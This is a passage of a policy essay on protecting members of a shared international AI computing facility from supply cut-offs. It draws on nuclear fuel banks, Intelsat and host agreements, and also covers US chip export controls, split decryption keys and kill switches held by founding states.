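An audit is useful only if the member can recover what it lost. Under the draft hosting agreement, a host that seriously or repeatedly breaches its duties may owe damages of 20 per cent of the cost of the computing hours affected, up to €1 million a year. For a $1 billion machine with a four-year life, the hardware alone costs about $28,500 an hour. If the whole machine were unavailable, the host would reach the limit in less than nine days and owe no further damages that year. Extra computing time would be a better remedy. The treaty could require the operator to return missing hours within a month, plus a premium, and to take them from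 the host's allocation if the host had used them.

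## Guaranteeing supply during a political dispute

Returning missing hours within a month is a reasonable remedy when chips break down. It helps a member much less during a dispute with the host's government, because the member's hospitals cannot wait a month and the host may refuse again. The treaty therefore also needs a supply assurance, a promise that delivery will continue during a political dispute or that someone will replace any supply the dispute interrupts. Nuclear planners have worked on such promises since the 1960s.

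### The ladder of fuel guarantees

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which only a few countries produce for export. A buyer can keep all its commitments and still lose its supply. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), written by an independent group of experts, warned that a supplier state might cut off a customer to gain leverage, for reasons unrelated to the spread of nuclear weapons. A customer that fears this has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. Fuel guarantees were meant to remove that reason.

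The experts arranged the options as a ladder, from simple promises to jointly owned plants:

| Arrangement | Who makes the promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier guarantee | Enrichment companies | Buyers may doubt a private company's promise, and its government can still refuse the export |
| Intergovernmental guarantee | A group of governments | Many governments must agree, and supplier states keep their right to refuse |
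| IAEA guarantee | The IAEA, backed by supplier states | The agency's 35-member Board of Governors must approve it |
| Converted national plant | The new joint owners | Buyers would need several plants in politically different countries |
| New joint plant | The joint owners | Long-term cost-sharing and management are difficult, and the market may not need the plant |

A shared computing facility is already at the top of this ladder, but its members still need the promises lower down because part ownership does not guarantee supply. Iran, for example, owned part of Eurodif but received no fuel from it.

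The experts considered the market the main protection for most buyers. Over two years, one power station in Finland bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. The world had more enrichment capacity than it needed, so a buyer that one supplier refused could usually find another. Computing has no such surplus, and the production and ownership of chips are so concentrated that a member may be unable to replace lost computing time at any reasonable price.

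The experts listed what a credible guarantee would need for buyers the market might fail to supply. The requirements included several suppliers that consent in advance, spare capacity, a fair price, a quick and reliable way to decide on a release, and a neutral judge of whether the buyer was in good standing. Two earlier international efforts, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation and the Committee on Assurances of Supply, had studied emergency stocks without agreeing on any mechanism.

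### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns an emergency stock of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, started the project in 2006 by pledging $50 million. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, NTI required IAEA members to give another $100 million and the Board to approve the plan.

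The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) lists the donors. NTI's money came from the investor Warren Buffett. The United States gave $49.5 million, the EU about $32 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, Norway $5 million and Kazakhstan $400,000. The money should keep the bank running for 20 years.

*Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), the IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan, limits the uranium bank to 60 full cylinders, which hold 90 tonnes. Kazakhstan pays for the building, electricity and local staff, and charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage. The IAEA pays for the uranium and its transport.

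A state that wants uranium from the bank must meet five conditions, according to the IAEA:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power station, by affecting either the availability of the fuel or its transfer;
- the state cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report concludes that the state has not diverted declared nuclear material;
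- the Board is not considering any safeguards issue in that state;
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check all its nuclear material, and the agreement will cover the new fuel.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The buyer signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of refilling the bank before the uranium leaves. The buyer may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

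The Board approved the bank in December 2010, and the first uranium arrived almost nine years later, in October 2019.

The bank has apparently never supplied anyone. The newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda (2026) reported in January that the bank held 60 containers, the most the host agreement allows, and that inspectors had tested all of them in 2023 and 2024. The bank's guarantee may discourage suppliers from cutting anyone off even if its fuel is never used, but nobody knows how quickly the bank would work in a real dispute. Its 90 tonnes is only enough to load one standard reactor once. If suppliers cut off two countries at the same time, the five conditions would not determine which of them should get the fuel.

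### How much discretion remains

The 2005 experts worried that an IAEA guarantee would make a buyer deal with 35 governments instead of one or a few. The Board reduced this problem by agreeing on the conditions in advance and leaving individual requests to the Director General. NTI considers the conditions largely objective, but adds that a state the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, might not trust the Director General to be neutral.

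However, the Board can still exclude a buyer. A state is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue there, even if the Board has not found any wrongdoing. Governments that want to stop a delivery could therefore try to put such an issue on the Board's agenda and keep it there.

By contrast, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wanted stricter conditions in the 2009 drafts. Goldschmidt (2009) would have allowed supply only if the agency's staff had found no sign of a possible proliferation concern, and asked why the conditions did not cover nuclear safety and security. His changes would have made it harder for a dangerous state to get fuel, but they would also have required officials to make another judgement, which they could have used as a reason to refuse.

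The Director General has some discretion too. The words "exceptional circumstances" are open to interpretation, and a state may find it hard to prove that it has tried every other source. The published conditions also set no deadline for a decision.

The host has less room to interfere, because the host agreement bars Kazakhstan from seizing the uranium, banning its export or obstructing its movement. The IAEA must give 90 days' notice of any export. That wait is acceptable for reactor fuel but would make a guarantee of computing access useless, because a cut-off can end much sooner. The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks.

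Under Kazakhstan's law *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), three arbitrators make the final decision in disputes with the IAEA. But each stage of choosing them can take six months before either side may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to step in. Forming the tribunal could therefore take a year, which is a quarter of an AI chip's life. A computing treaty should give the member its replacement computing time first and let arbitrators decide afterward who was right.

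Supplier states keep more power over the IAEA's LEU Bank than its host, Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA made transit agreements with Russia and China, which both enrich uranium themselves. The contract for transit through Russia is with Tenex (World Nuclear News, *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*), a state-owned company that sells enriched uranium. Two routes are safer than one, but Russia and China could still block both.

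The buyer also needs a factory to turn the uranium into fuel. The bank stores it as uranium hexafluoride, which is easy to keep and transport. The 2005 experts explained that finished fuel would be impractical to store because manufacturers tailor it to a particular reactor. A state could therefore receive uranium from the bank but have no manufacturer allowed to make it into fuel.

### The Russian reserve and the British promise

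Russia proposed its own reserve, at Angarsk in Siberia, in September 2007 (Harvey, *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*). The reserve contains 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, worth about $250 million when the IAEA's Board approved it in 2009. According to the IAEA, Russia pays for the reserve's upkeep and refills it with the proceeds from buyers, who pay the market price. The IAEA explained at the time that its Director General decides whether a buyer is eligible and then asks Russia to deliver the uranium to St Petersburg.

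Russia doesn't choose who buys fuel from the Angarsk reserve, but delivery still depends on Russia. The reserve therefore protects a state well if the United States or a European supplier refuses to sell, but poorly if Russia refuses. World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve* includes a broader objection to such schemes, that a state refused by other governments would have to ask the same governments for fuel through the IAEA. A stock that the IAEA already owns partly answers this objection.

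Eight countries on the IAEA's Board voted against the Angarsk reserve. A year later, 28 voted for the IAEA's own bank and none voted against it. Opposition may have fallen partly because the IAEA would own the uranium in its bank, though some of the Board's members had also changed between the votes.

*Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (IAEA, 2011) sets out a British proposal to guarantee fuel supply without a stockpile. The supplier state, the buyer's state and the IAEA would sign an agreement alongside an ordinary commercial contract. The supplier state would attach a copy of the export licence and promise not to interrupt deliveries. The supplier state would issue the licence once the IAEA's Director General had confirmed that the buyer met conditions much like the fuel bank's.

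The British model is useful because the government gives its consent before any dispute begins. But the government's promise applies only "so far as it is able", and it can suspend the licence if its international obligations or published export standards require this. The agreement doesn't prevent it from changing those standards. If it suspends the licence, it can ask for the return of uranium already delivered. The agreement lasts at most three years, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation unless they agree on another method.

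The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 would probably have broken a promise like this, because the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis. Foreign users would then have had a strong legal argument, but no one to enforce the promise.

| | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve | British model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | None |
| Who decides | The IAEA's Director General | The IAEA's Director General | The supplier state, after the Director General confirms eligibility |
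| Price | Full cost of refilling the bank | Market price | Price in the existing contract |
| How a state could still block supply | By refusing transit or fuel manufacture | Russia could fail to deliver | The supplier state could apply or change its export standards |

A computing treaty could combine the IAEA's ownership of its stock with the advance consent in the British model. When it joined, each state with a site would sign the licences needed for every other member to use that site remotely for as long as the machines lasted. The export rules in force on the day of signature would apply throughout. For fuel reserves that exist only as suppliers' promises, PNNL, an American government laboratory, similarly advised the IAEA to settle export licensing with the suppliers in advance.

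### Intelsat's duty to serve everyone

Intelsat charged equal rates as part of a general duty to provide international services to all areas of the world without discrimination. Its Assembly of member states reviewed the general rules on charges and capacity to make sure they were fair.

Wear (1995), who was Intelsat's general counsel, writes in *INTELSAT* that the organisation gave priority to basic telephone networks and guaranteed "lifeline" connections to small and poor countries. It had 136 signatories but served more than 200 countries and territories, because non-members could also buy capacity. Its competitors did not have to serve unprofitable routes. Unlike Intelsat, they could offer discounts to attract customers and charge more where demand was high.

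When Intelsat became a private company in 2001, its member states kept a small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, to supervise its public duties. The company still had to maintain worldwide coverage, serve its lifeline customers and give non-discriminatory access. But non-discrimination now meant a fair and equal opportunity to use the system, instead of equal rates. Special contracts protected lifeline customers' prices until 2013. The company later went through bankruptcy, and its rival SES bought it in 2025.

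The duty narrowed once a company with shareholders had to carry it out. A computing treaty that puts a private company in charge of the machines should attach the members' access rights to the site, so that they also bind any later owner.

A duty of equal treatment would stop a computing facility from refusing to serve one member or charging it more than the others. It would not help if the facility closed to everyone, as happened when Anthropic switched off two models for all its users in June 2026. Intelsat's duty of equal treatment also gave customers weak remedies. The investors' meeting could consider a user's complaint and express its views, but a user that had lost its service would have needed a replacement.

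### Three kinds of computing reserve

Computing time, unlike nuclear fuel, cannot be stored. A country can keep uranium for years and still use all of it, but a chip that stands idle today cannot do twice the work tomorrow. A computing facility can still create a reserve in three ways.

Idle machines are the simplest reserve and the most expensive. On a $1 billion machine with a four-year life, keeping 10 per cent of the chips idle wastes $25 million of hardware a year. The fuel bank's whole budget averages about $7.5 million a year, and its uranium remains usable, whereas idle chips become outdated.

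The facility can make the reserve much cheaper by selling its spare time at a discount to **interruptible users**, who agree to leave at short notice. ECMWF similarly fills the gaps between urgent forecasts with research jobs. If these users paid 60 per cent of the normal hardware cost, the reserve would cost the members $10 million a year instead of $25 million. However, they may come to depend on the machines and lobby against leaving. Their contracts should let the operator stop their work automatically, and the facility should not sell reserve time to emergency services.

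**Replacement time at other sites** doesn't require keeping spare hardware idle, but it may be unavailable when all the sites are busy. The 2005 experts saw another weakness in reserves based on suppliers' promises. Worried buyers would have to rely on uranium held in the countries they trusted least. A computing group would have the same problem if one government controlled all its backup sites. It should have backup sites in several countries, and the company that runs the main site should not also run all the backups.

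The sites should also be far apart. Stauffacher describes how attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A reserve site in a nearby city might also have failed.

A backup site is useful only if the member can start work there immediately. The member's models and data must already be stored there, because a government that cuts off access can also prevent the member from copying its files. The member must also have tested its software on the backup chips. Otherwise it may get access to chips it cannot use, like a power station that receives uranium but cannot get it made into fuel.

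### Losing 30 per cent of the time

Suppose Arden, Belmar and Corrin share 10,000 accelerators, with 3,000 in Arden and 3,500 in each of the other two countries. They give a tenth of each site to interruptible users and divide the remaining 9,000 accelerators in proportion to what each country paid. Belmar's 30 per cent share is 2,700 accelerators. Of these, 810 are in Arden, so the Arden site supplies 30 per cent of Belmar's computing time.

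Arden then quarrels with Belmar and blocks its access to the site. Belmar is left with 1,890 accelerators, while Arden can use the other 810 itself.

The least disruptive remedy is a swap. Arden has 2,835 accelerators at the sites in Belmar and Corrin, and the operators there can give 810 of them to Belmar. Arden keeps the 810 it took from Belmar at its own site, so both states have as much computing power as before, and Corrin and the interruptible users lose none. The swap also gives Arden less reason to block Belmar, because doing so gains it no computing power.

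The swap would not work if the Arden site closed completely, for example after an attack or a foreign order to its operator. The members would then have to stop the interruptible work at the other two sites and share all 7,000 remaining accelerators:

| Accelerators available to | Normal operation | Arden blocks Belmar, no remedy | Arden blocks Belmar, with a swap | Arden site closes, reserve released |
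|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 4,050 | 4,860 | 4,050 | 3,150 |
| Belmar | 2,700 | 1,890 | 2,700 | 2,100 |
| Corrin | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1,750 |
| Interruptible users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The reserve cuts each member's loss of computing power when the site closes from 30 per cent to 22 per cent. To avoid any loss, the group would have to set aside 30 per cent of every site, at a cost of up to $75 million a year for a $1 billion facility. That is probably too much. Most members could protect their public services by delaying training runs, so a reserve of about 10 per cent seems more sensible.

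A large training run would be harder to move than a public service. Belmar's replacement accelerators might be split between two countries, so Belmar would have to prepare before the dispute to train across distant sites.

The swap also works only if the host has enough computing time elsewhere. If all 10,000 accelerators were in Arden, the other members would have nothing to take in exchange. A group that can afford only one site should buy a standby contract in another country, even if it covers only essential services.

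### A release rule

The rule should not depend on why the supply stopped. Russia's reserve at Angarsk covers disruptions unrelated to technical or commercial problems, so somebody has to decide what caused the disruption. A host that wanted to hurt a partner could claim that its cooling system had failed. Missing hours are much easier to prove than a political motive. A computing treaty could include a rule like this:

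1. A member may claim replacement time if, for 24 hours in a row, a site has supplied less than 90 per cent of the computing time due to it. Agreed maintenance and the member's own mistakes do not count.
2. The facility's Director-General checks the records and decides within 24 hours of the claim. If the Director-General is a citizen of the host state or the claimant, the deputy decides.
3. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the replacement starts automatically.
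4. If the host is still using the site, the replacement comes from the host's time at other sites. If that is not enough, or the site has closed, the operators use the reserve. The members share any remaining loss in proportion to their normal allocations.
5. The member pays its normal price. Arbitrators decide later who should bear any extra cost, and a member that made a false claim must return the time.
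6. The replacement continues until the site resumes normal service. Only the arbitrators can end it earlier.
7. A member keeps this right unless a formal suspension has taken effect. An accusation or an open investigation is not enough.

If Belmar claimed as soon as it could, it would wait at most 48 hours and lose about 39,000 chip-hours, or 2 per cent of its monthly total. A hospital could not accept even that, so essential services should run at two sites all the time and switch over without waiting for a decision.

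The seventh point avoids the weakness in the fuel bank's conditions, since the council could not stop a replacement by opening an inquiry. But a member under serious suspicion would also keep its computing time until the others formally suspended it. The treaty could allow an exception for immediate danger, such as a cyberattack launched from the shared machines. The operator could then stop that job, but not the member's other work.

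The Director-General's decision has little effect unless the staff at the other sites carry it out. The operators should therefore accept the rule in their contracts, and the host governments should approve it in the licences they sign on joining. The facility should also practise, for example by cutting one member off from one site for a day each year, without warning, and measuring how long it takes to replace the lost access.

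## Limiting the power of host states and chip suppliers

A release rule can move a member's work to another site, but it cannot make a host reopen its building or make the US government license the next delivery of chips. The founders need a separate agreement with each host, and one with the supplier's government if that government is willing. They can also divide physical control of the machines and models so that no single state can misuse them.

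### What a host agreement can protect

A host agreement sets a facility's legal protections and the host state's duties, and usually centres on immunity from the host's taxes, courts and seizures. ECMWF, the European weather centre, justifies this immunity on the grounds that no member should profit at the expense of the others that fund the Centre, and that no member's laws should take precedence over those of the rest. Without immunity, a 2 per cent property tax on a $1 billion machine would bring the host $20 million in the first year, most of it from its partners.

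The exact wording matters when a contractor runs the machines or a bank owns them. ECMWF's hosting agreement with Germany (ECMWF, 2024) defines its premises, including equipment, by possession and use, whoever owns them. Leased chips would therefore be protected, but chips in a private operator's possession might not be. The UK government (2024) accepted broader wording for the European Forest Institute, a research organisation. No British authority may seize, requisition or freeze the institute's property, whoever holds it, except in a few court cases. A computing treaty should use both clauses.

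The agreement should cover at least five subjects:

| Subject | What the host should promise | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Officials enter only with the director's consent, except in an emergency | Close the roads around the site |
| Data | Each member's data stay under that member's law | Cut the network connection |
| Staff | Visas and work permits for all members' nationals, and immunity for official acts | Put pressure on local employees |
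| Power supply | The same priority as hospitals in a shortage | Cut the power and dispute the damages |
| Removal of equipment | An export permit issued in advance, with a deadline for customs checks | Delay until the chips are obsolete |

The clause on staff is easy to overlook. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered the company's own foreign employees, and a similar order at a shared facility could leave only the host's citizens to run it.

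CERN has two host states, Switzerland and France, and needed an agreement with each. Its convention took effect in September 1954, but the agreement on its legal status in Switzerland dates from June 1955 and the French one from September 1965, according to the preamble of a later protocol published by Overheid.nl (2007). CERN also lists a lease with each country and a three-party agreement with both. CERN's *Draft Agreement between the Government of the French Republic, the Federal Council* shows that the three-party agreement covers radiation protection and the safety of CERN's facilities. CERN's largest accelerator crosses the border, so without this agreement two sets of safety rules could apply to the same tunnel.

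Computing sites that train a model together need common rules for similar reasons. If one host required local inspectors to examine every program, the whole training run would have to wait for them. The founders should also sign the host agreements before they order chips. A nine-month gap did little harm to CERN, which did not yet have a laboratory, but a $1 billion machine with a four-year life would lose almost $190 million in value over that time.

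ECMWF negotiated its data centre in Bologna while it still had a choice of hosts. Italy won an international tender, and the member states' representatives approved its offer in June 2017. The agreements with Italy were annexed to the resolution (ECMWF, 2017), so the members could see the legal, financial and technical terms before committing. The terms included options for more space, according to an ECMWF press kit (2017).

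Dell'Acqua, Thomas and colleagues describe in *ECMWF's new data centre in Italy* how the Emilia-Romagna region provided the land, an old tobacco factory and the design, and promised to deliver a working data centre. Builders started in December 2018 and had finished by the end of 2021, four and a half years after the vote. That is longer than the useful life of an AI chip, so a computing group should choose its site early but wait as long as it can to choose its chips. It should also keep the second-best bidder's offer open for as long as possible, because the host's bargaining power grows once the other members have paid for a building.

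### Digital embassies

While a host agreement of this kind protects an organisation, a digital embassy protects one state's data and computing on another state's territory, where they remain under the first state's law. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep government data and essential registries in a protected facility there, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). Monaco signed a similar one with Luxembourg in 2021.

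Bahrain uses a domestic law instead of a treaty to let foreign jurisdictions apply their own laws to designated cloud systems, subject to approval in each case. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law with three types of hub, ranging from a private site that operates only under the guest country's law to a shared one where foreign law covers only the foreign workloads. A host can pass such a law faster than it can negotiate a treaty, but its legislature can repeal the law without the guest's consent.

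The Forum's May 2026 framework is a non-binding guide for negotiators, but several of its suggestions would suit a computing treaty. Guests could encrypt their data without giving an intermediary the keys, and the operator would log every access request from the host. An independent body, such as a joint commission, would review audits. The operator would also rehearse moving data and programs to another site, so that a guest could leave without depending on one company's software.

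The framework is less useful on computing time. It suggests that time-limited protections could stop a surge in the host's demand from displacing its guests, but gives no amounts or penalties. Estonia's backup probably uses very little of Luxembourg's capacity. A guest with a right to 2,700 accelerators during a shortage would be a much greater burden. Estonia and Luxembourg are also allies in the EU and NATO, so their arrangement is weak evidence of how a host would treat a guest it had quarrelled with.

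### What immunity cannot stop

Because immunity depends on the host's own courts and officials to uphold it, it protects a facility well against a local creditor or tax office but poorly against a government that has decided to break the agreement. The facility could go to arbitration, but its machines might stand idle until it won.

The host can also act through private companies, without entering the protected building. It could order the electricity supplier, the network operator or the maintenance contractor to stop work. The agreement should count such orders as a breach.

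The agreement does not bind outsiders. Full diplomatic protection would not have reduced the damage from the attacks on Gulf data centres in June 2026.

Moving the machines out of a hostile host state is slow and may require the consent of another government besides the host's. If the chips are American, moving them to another country counts as a reexport under US law and may need a licence from the US government.

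### How American controls follow chips abroad

US export controls apply to American goods anywhere in the world and to anything shipped from the United States. They also cover foreign goods with more than a set share of American content, normally 25 per cent, and some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains. The last category, called foreign direct products, matters most for AI because chip factories around the world use American tools. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence, even once it is part of a foreign server.

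Not every export covered by the rules needs a licence. Before November 2026, exporters needed one to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company, wherever it operated, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country on a US list of arms-embargoed states.

US chip export rules change often. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced worldwide licensing but exempted 18 partners (listed in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on some chip exports to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In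 November 2026 it tightened the rules on rented computing and formally repealed the 2025 rule. A facility that bought its chips in January 2025 would have faced all these changes within two years.

The 2025 exemption could also have divided a group of partners. Of the six countries behind the LUMI-AI supercomputer, it covered Finland, Norway and Denmark but not Estonia, Poland and Czechia. The machine will be in Finland, so it would have been exempt, but a large second site in Poland would have needed a licence.

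### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as a result. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

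An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip capability. TechCrunch equated this limit with about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is 7.5 per cent of a facility with 10,000 such chips.

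Four features of the rule would affect a shared facility:

- **Linked sites count together.** Data centres that operate as one pool share a single limit, so spreading customers across member countries would not avoid it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- **The rule applies after delivery.** If a data centre starts providing restricted access with chips it already has, it needs permission from BIS. Existing providers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, which means until 17 February 2027 (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).
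- **Operators must know their customers' owners.** If a data centre cannot provide this information, the exporter must resolve the problem before it ships any chips.
- **Indirect use counts.** The rule also covers customers from other countries that train models for companies from the embargoed countries, or supply models to them.

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to its list of destinations that require licences, with an exception for American companies. It tightened the terms for the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among pre-approved companies are exempt. A group with members in Brazil or the Gulf, such as the one Macron proposed in September, might therefore need licences for sites there but not for sites in France or Canada.

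The rule doesn't stop most middle powers from using their own shared machines. It matters to them because Washington now regulates who may use a foreign data centre remotely, by attaching conditions to the chips inside. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use of software counts as an export, but that argument would give a computing facility little protection because this rule applies to its hardware.

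A facility may also find that it has broken a rule it thought it was following. BIS maintains that a 2023 control already covered chips exported for rental to Chinese companies, although the text did not expressly say so. It advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. According to Holland & Knight (2026), earlier guidance allowed legitimate data centres to continue using and servicing their existing chips, but only "until further notice from BIS".

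### Dependence inside a national project

Noetra, a Japanese AI project with 44 investors, shows that a country can own and host a cluster and still depend on a foreign supplier. No foreign government has a vote on how Noetra uses the cluster. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda lead the consortium, and the Japanese state is providing an initial ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion), according to TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs*. The total could reach ¥1 trillion over five years, subject to annual reviews.

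However, nearly all the important technology comes from one American company. NVIDIA will supply 27,500 Rubin GPUs, 13,750 processors, the networking equipment and the reference design for the data centre (NVIDIA, 2026). It also offers software and its own open models for developers to use alongside Noetra's. If the US government blocked the GPUs, Noetra would have to redesign the network and rewrite much of its software to use another company's chips.

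Noetra's timetable adds to its exposure because most deliveries will fall under whatever rules apply one or two years from now. Noetra plans to start construction in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, according to Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure*. The racks alone may cost $1.9–2.7 billion, and a refusal could leave Noetra with a building, a 140-megawatt power supply and few chips.

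A refusal seems unlikely at present, because Japan is a close American ally, was on the 2025 list of exempt partners and is not among the countries that BIS added in November. Dependence on the United States will ordinarily mean supervision, probably. For example, if Noetra rented a large part of the cluster to a Japanese company that trained a model for a Chinese car maker, the arrangement could need an American licence.

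### Could Washington promise licences in advance?

The most direct remedy is a treaty in which the United States agrees to license chips, spare parts and remote use for the life of a facility. The members cannot guarantee these licenses among themselves, because American exporters must obey American law even if the host state has promised to allow deliveries.

The United States has good reasons to keep its discretion over licences. BIS designed the November rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing controls, which some had done through permitted sales. If the United States had promised several Asian countries irrevocable licences in 2023, it could not have closed that gap without breaking its promise. A member's government might also change sides, or a new AI model might turn out to be far more useful for cyberattacks than expected. Each additional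 member increases these risks, because the facility is only as secure as the country with the weakest checks on its customers.

A narrower promise might be acceptable. American practice already includes advance approval for trusted buyers. The 2025 rule let approved companies build data centres in many countries under a single authorisation, although BIS abolished that programme in November 2026. The exception for pre-approved companies in the Emirates is similar. A shared facility could ask for one authorisation covering all its sites and in return accept American audits of its customer checks.

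The agreement should also limit the response to a breach. The operator would cut off the customer responsible within hours, and if it failed to do so, the United States could suspend new deliveries. The United States could order the other members' work to stop only if the facility itself had become a danger, and it should have to explain its reasons to a small panel with security clearance. These terms would let the United States respond to misuse while making a complete shutdown harder to justify.

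Even if the promise were signed as an executive agreement, a later president could withdraw from it, and a treaty that needed Senate approval would take much longer to conclude. The main benefit of a signed promise would be advance notice of a withdrawal. If withdrawal took effect only after 12 months, members could install the chips they had already ordered and look for others.

### Stockpiles, other suppliers and older chips

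Stockpiling works much less well for chips than for reactor fuel. A second set of Noetra's GPUs would cost $1.5 billion at about $55,000 each, a price that TechSpot attributes to Morgan Stanley. If the GPUs had a four-year life, they would lose about $375 million in value each year in a warehouse. A stock of spare parts is more sensible. Spare GPUs equal to 5 per cent of the cluster would cost about $76 million and could keep the cluster running through a long dispute.

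Buying from several suppliers protects a facility from shortages and high prices, but not necessarily from American export controls. Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American, and a chip designed in Europe would probably still be made by TSMC. The November rule also requires a licence whenever a factory transfers certain advanced chips for a designer that lacks American approval or authorisation. Designers based in Israel and other countries outside a favoured group cannot obtain the authorisation and must apply for approval.

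Using Chinese chips would reduce dependence on the United States but could put the supply of American chips at risk. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" its rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A facility that used both might lose access to American hardware and then depend on Beijing instead, which few middle powers are likely to consider an improvement.

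Older chips are the most practical fallback for public services. Chips that are too slow to train a leading model can still run one for hospitals and tax offices, so the facility should keep some of its old chips when it buys new ones. The old chips are expensive to run, however. If a new chip does three times as much work with the same electricity, an old one needs three times the electricity for the same work. Old chips also need repairs, which the supplier's government could restrict.

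### Leverage through lithography and memory

The United States depends on its allies too. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Forethought suggests that such countries could try to win a share of control over AGI by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment from the United States, or to supply China instead. It admits that many such threats look unlikely today but thinks they would become more credible if governments believed AGI was close.

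This leverage is better suited to negotiating a supply agreement than to ending a cut-off. Washington can stop a delivery or a remote service within hours. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, existing factories would keep producing chips, and a shortage would build over months or years. It would also hurt every other country that buys chips, including the rest of the group. A halt to memory shipments would work faster, but South Korea would be risking its exports and its military alliance for the sake of its partners.

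Washington could also weaken the threat to supply China by withdrawing exceptions to its direct-product rules. These rules already cover some foreign chipmaking equipment bound for China, but they make exceptions for companies from certain allied countries. The EU and South Korea have also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, which would make an open threat more awkward.

A group that includes the Netherlands and South Korea should still bargain with the United States before it signs large orders. It could offer reliable supplies of chipmaking equipment and memory chips in exchange for a notice period on American licences. Both sides would then lose something if the United States cut off the facility. A group without either country has little to offer except money.

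### Dividing sites and keys

Physical control of computers can protect members if a host country breaks its promises. Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project, "Intelsat for AGI", would put half of the computers in the United States and half in other founding countries. The split is meant to make the project attractive to Washington and to use cheaper American electricity. If the United States seized its half, the other founders would together still have as much computing power as the United States had taken, but their machines might be spread over eight countries and hard to use together.

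Each founder would also hold part of the key to the project's encrypted model weights. A standard technique called secret sharing can divide a key into *n* parts so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing. Any *k* states could then decrypt the weights, and any *n* − *k* + 1 states could prevent this by refusing. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, six could decrypt the weights and four could block decryption, so the United States alone could do neither. Each founder would have a veto only if the rule required all nine parts.

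Divided keys protect a stored model much better than a running one. The weights have to be decrypted before a chip can use them, and the host has physical access to the chip. Some GPUs can protect data during processing, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that this did not yet work for jobs spread over many GPUs, though Nvidia planned to add it. It also found that such systems generally do not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that a host may need to compromise only one device to copy a model.

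### Who can switch the machines off

"Intelsat for AGI" would also give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought intends the switches to deter the United States from taking over the machines after the project develops AGI. It does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one could, each of the nine founders would have a veto over the whole operation, however few board votes it held.

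Suppose each founder has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of wanting to shut the facility down. If any one founder can do so alone, the chance of a shutdown in a given year is 37 per cent. If two must agree, it falls to 7 per cent, and if three must agree, to less than 1 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. A founder could also use the threat of a shutdown to win concessions on money or computing time.

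A facility can also have a switch that works the other way round, so that the machines stop unless states keep renewing a digital licence. The number of signatures then has the opposite effect:

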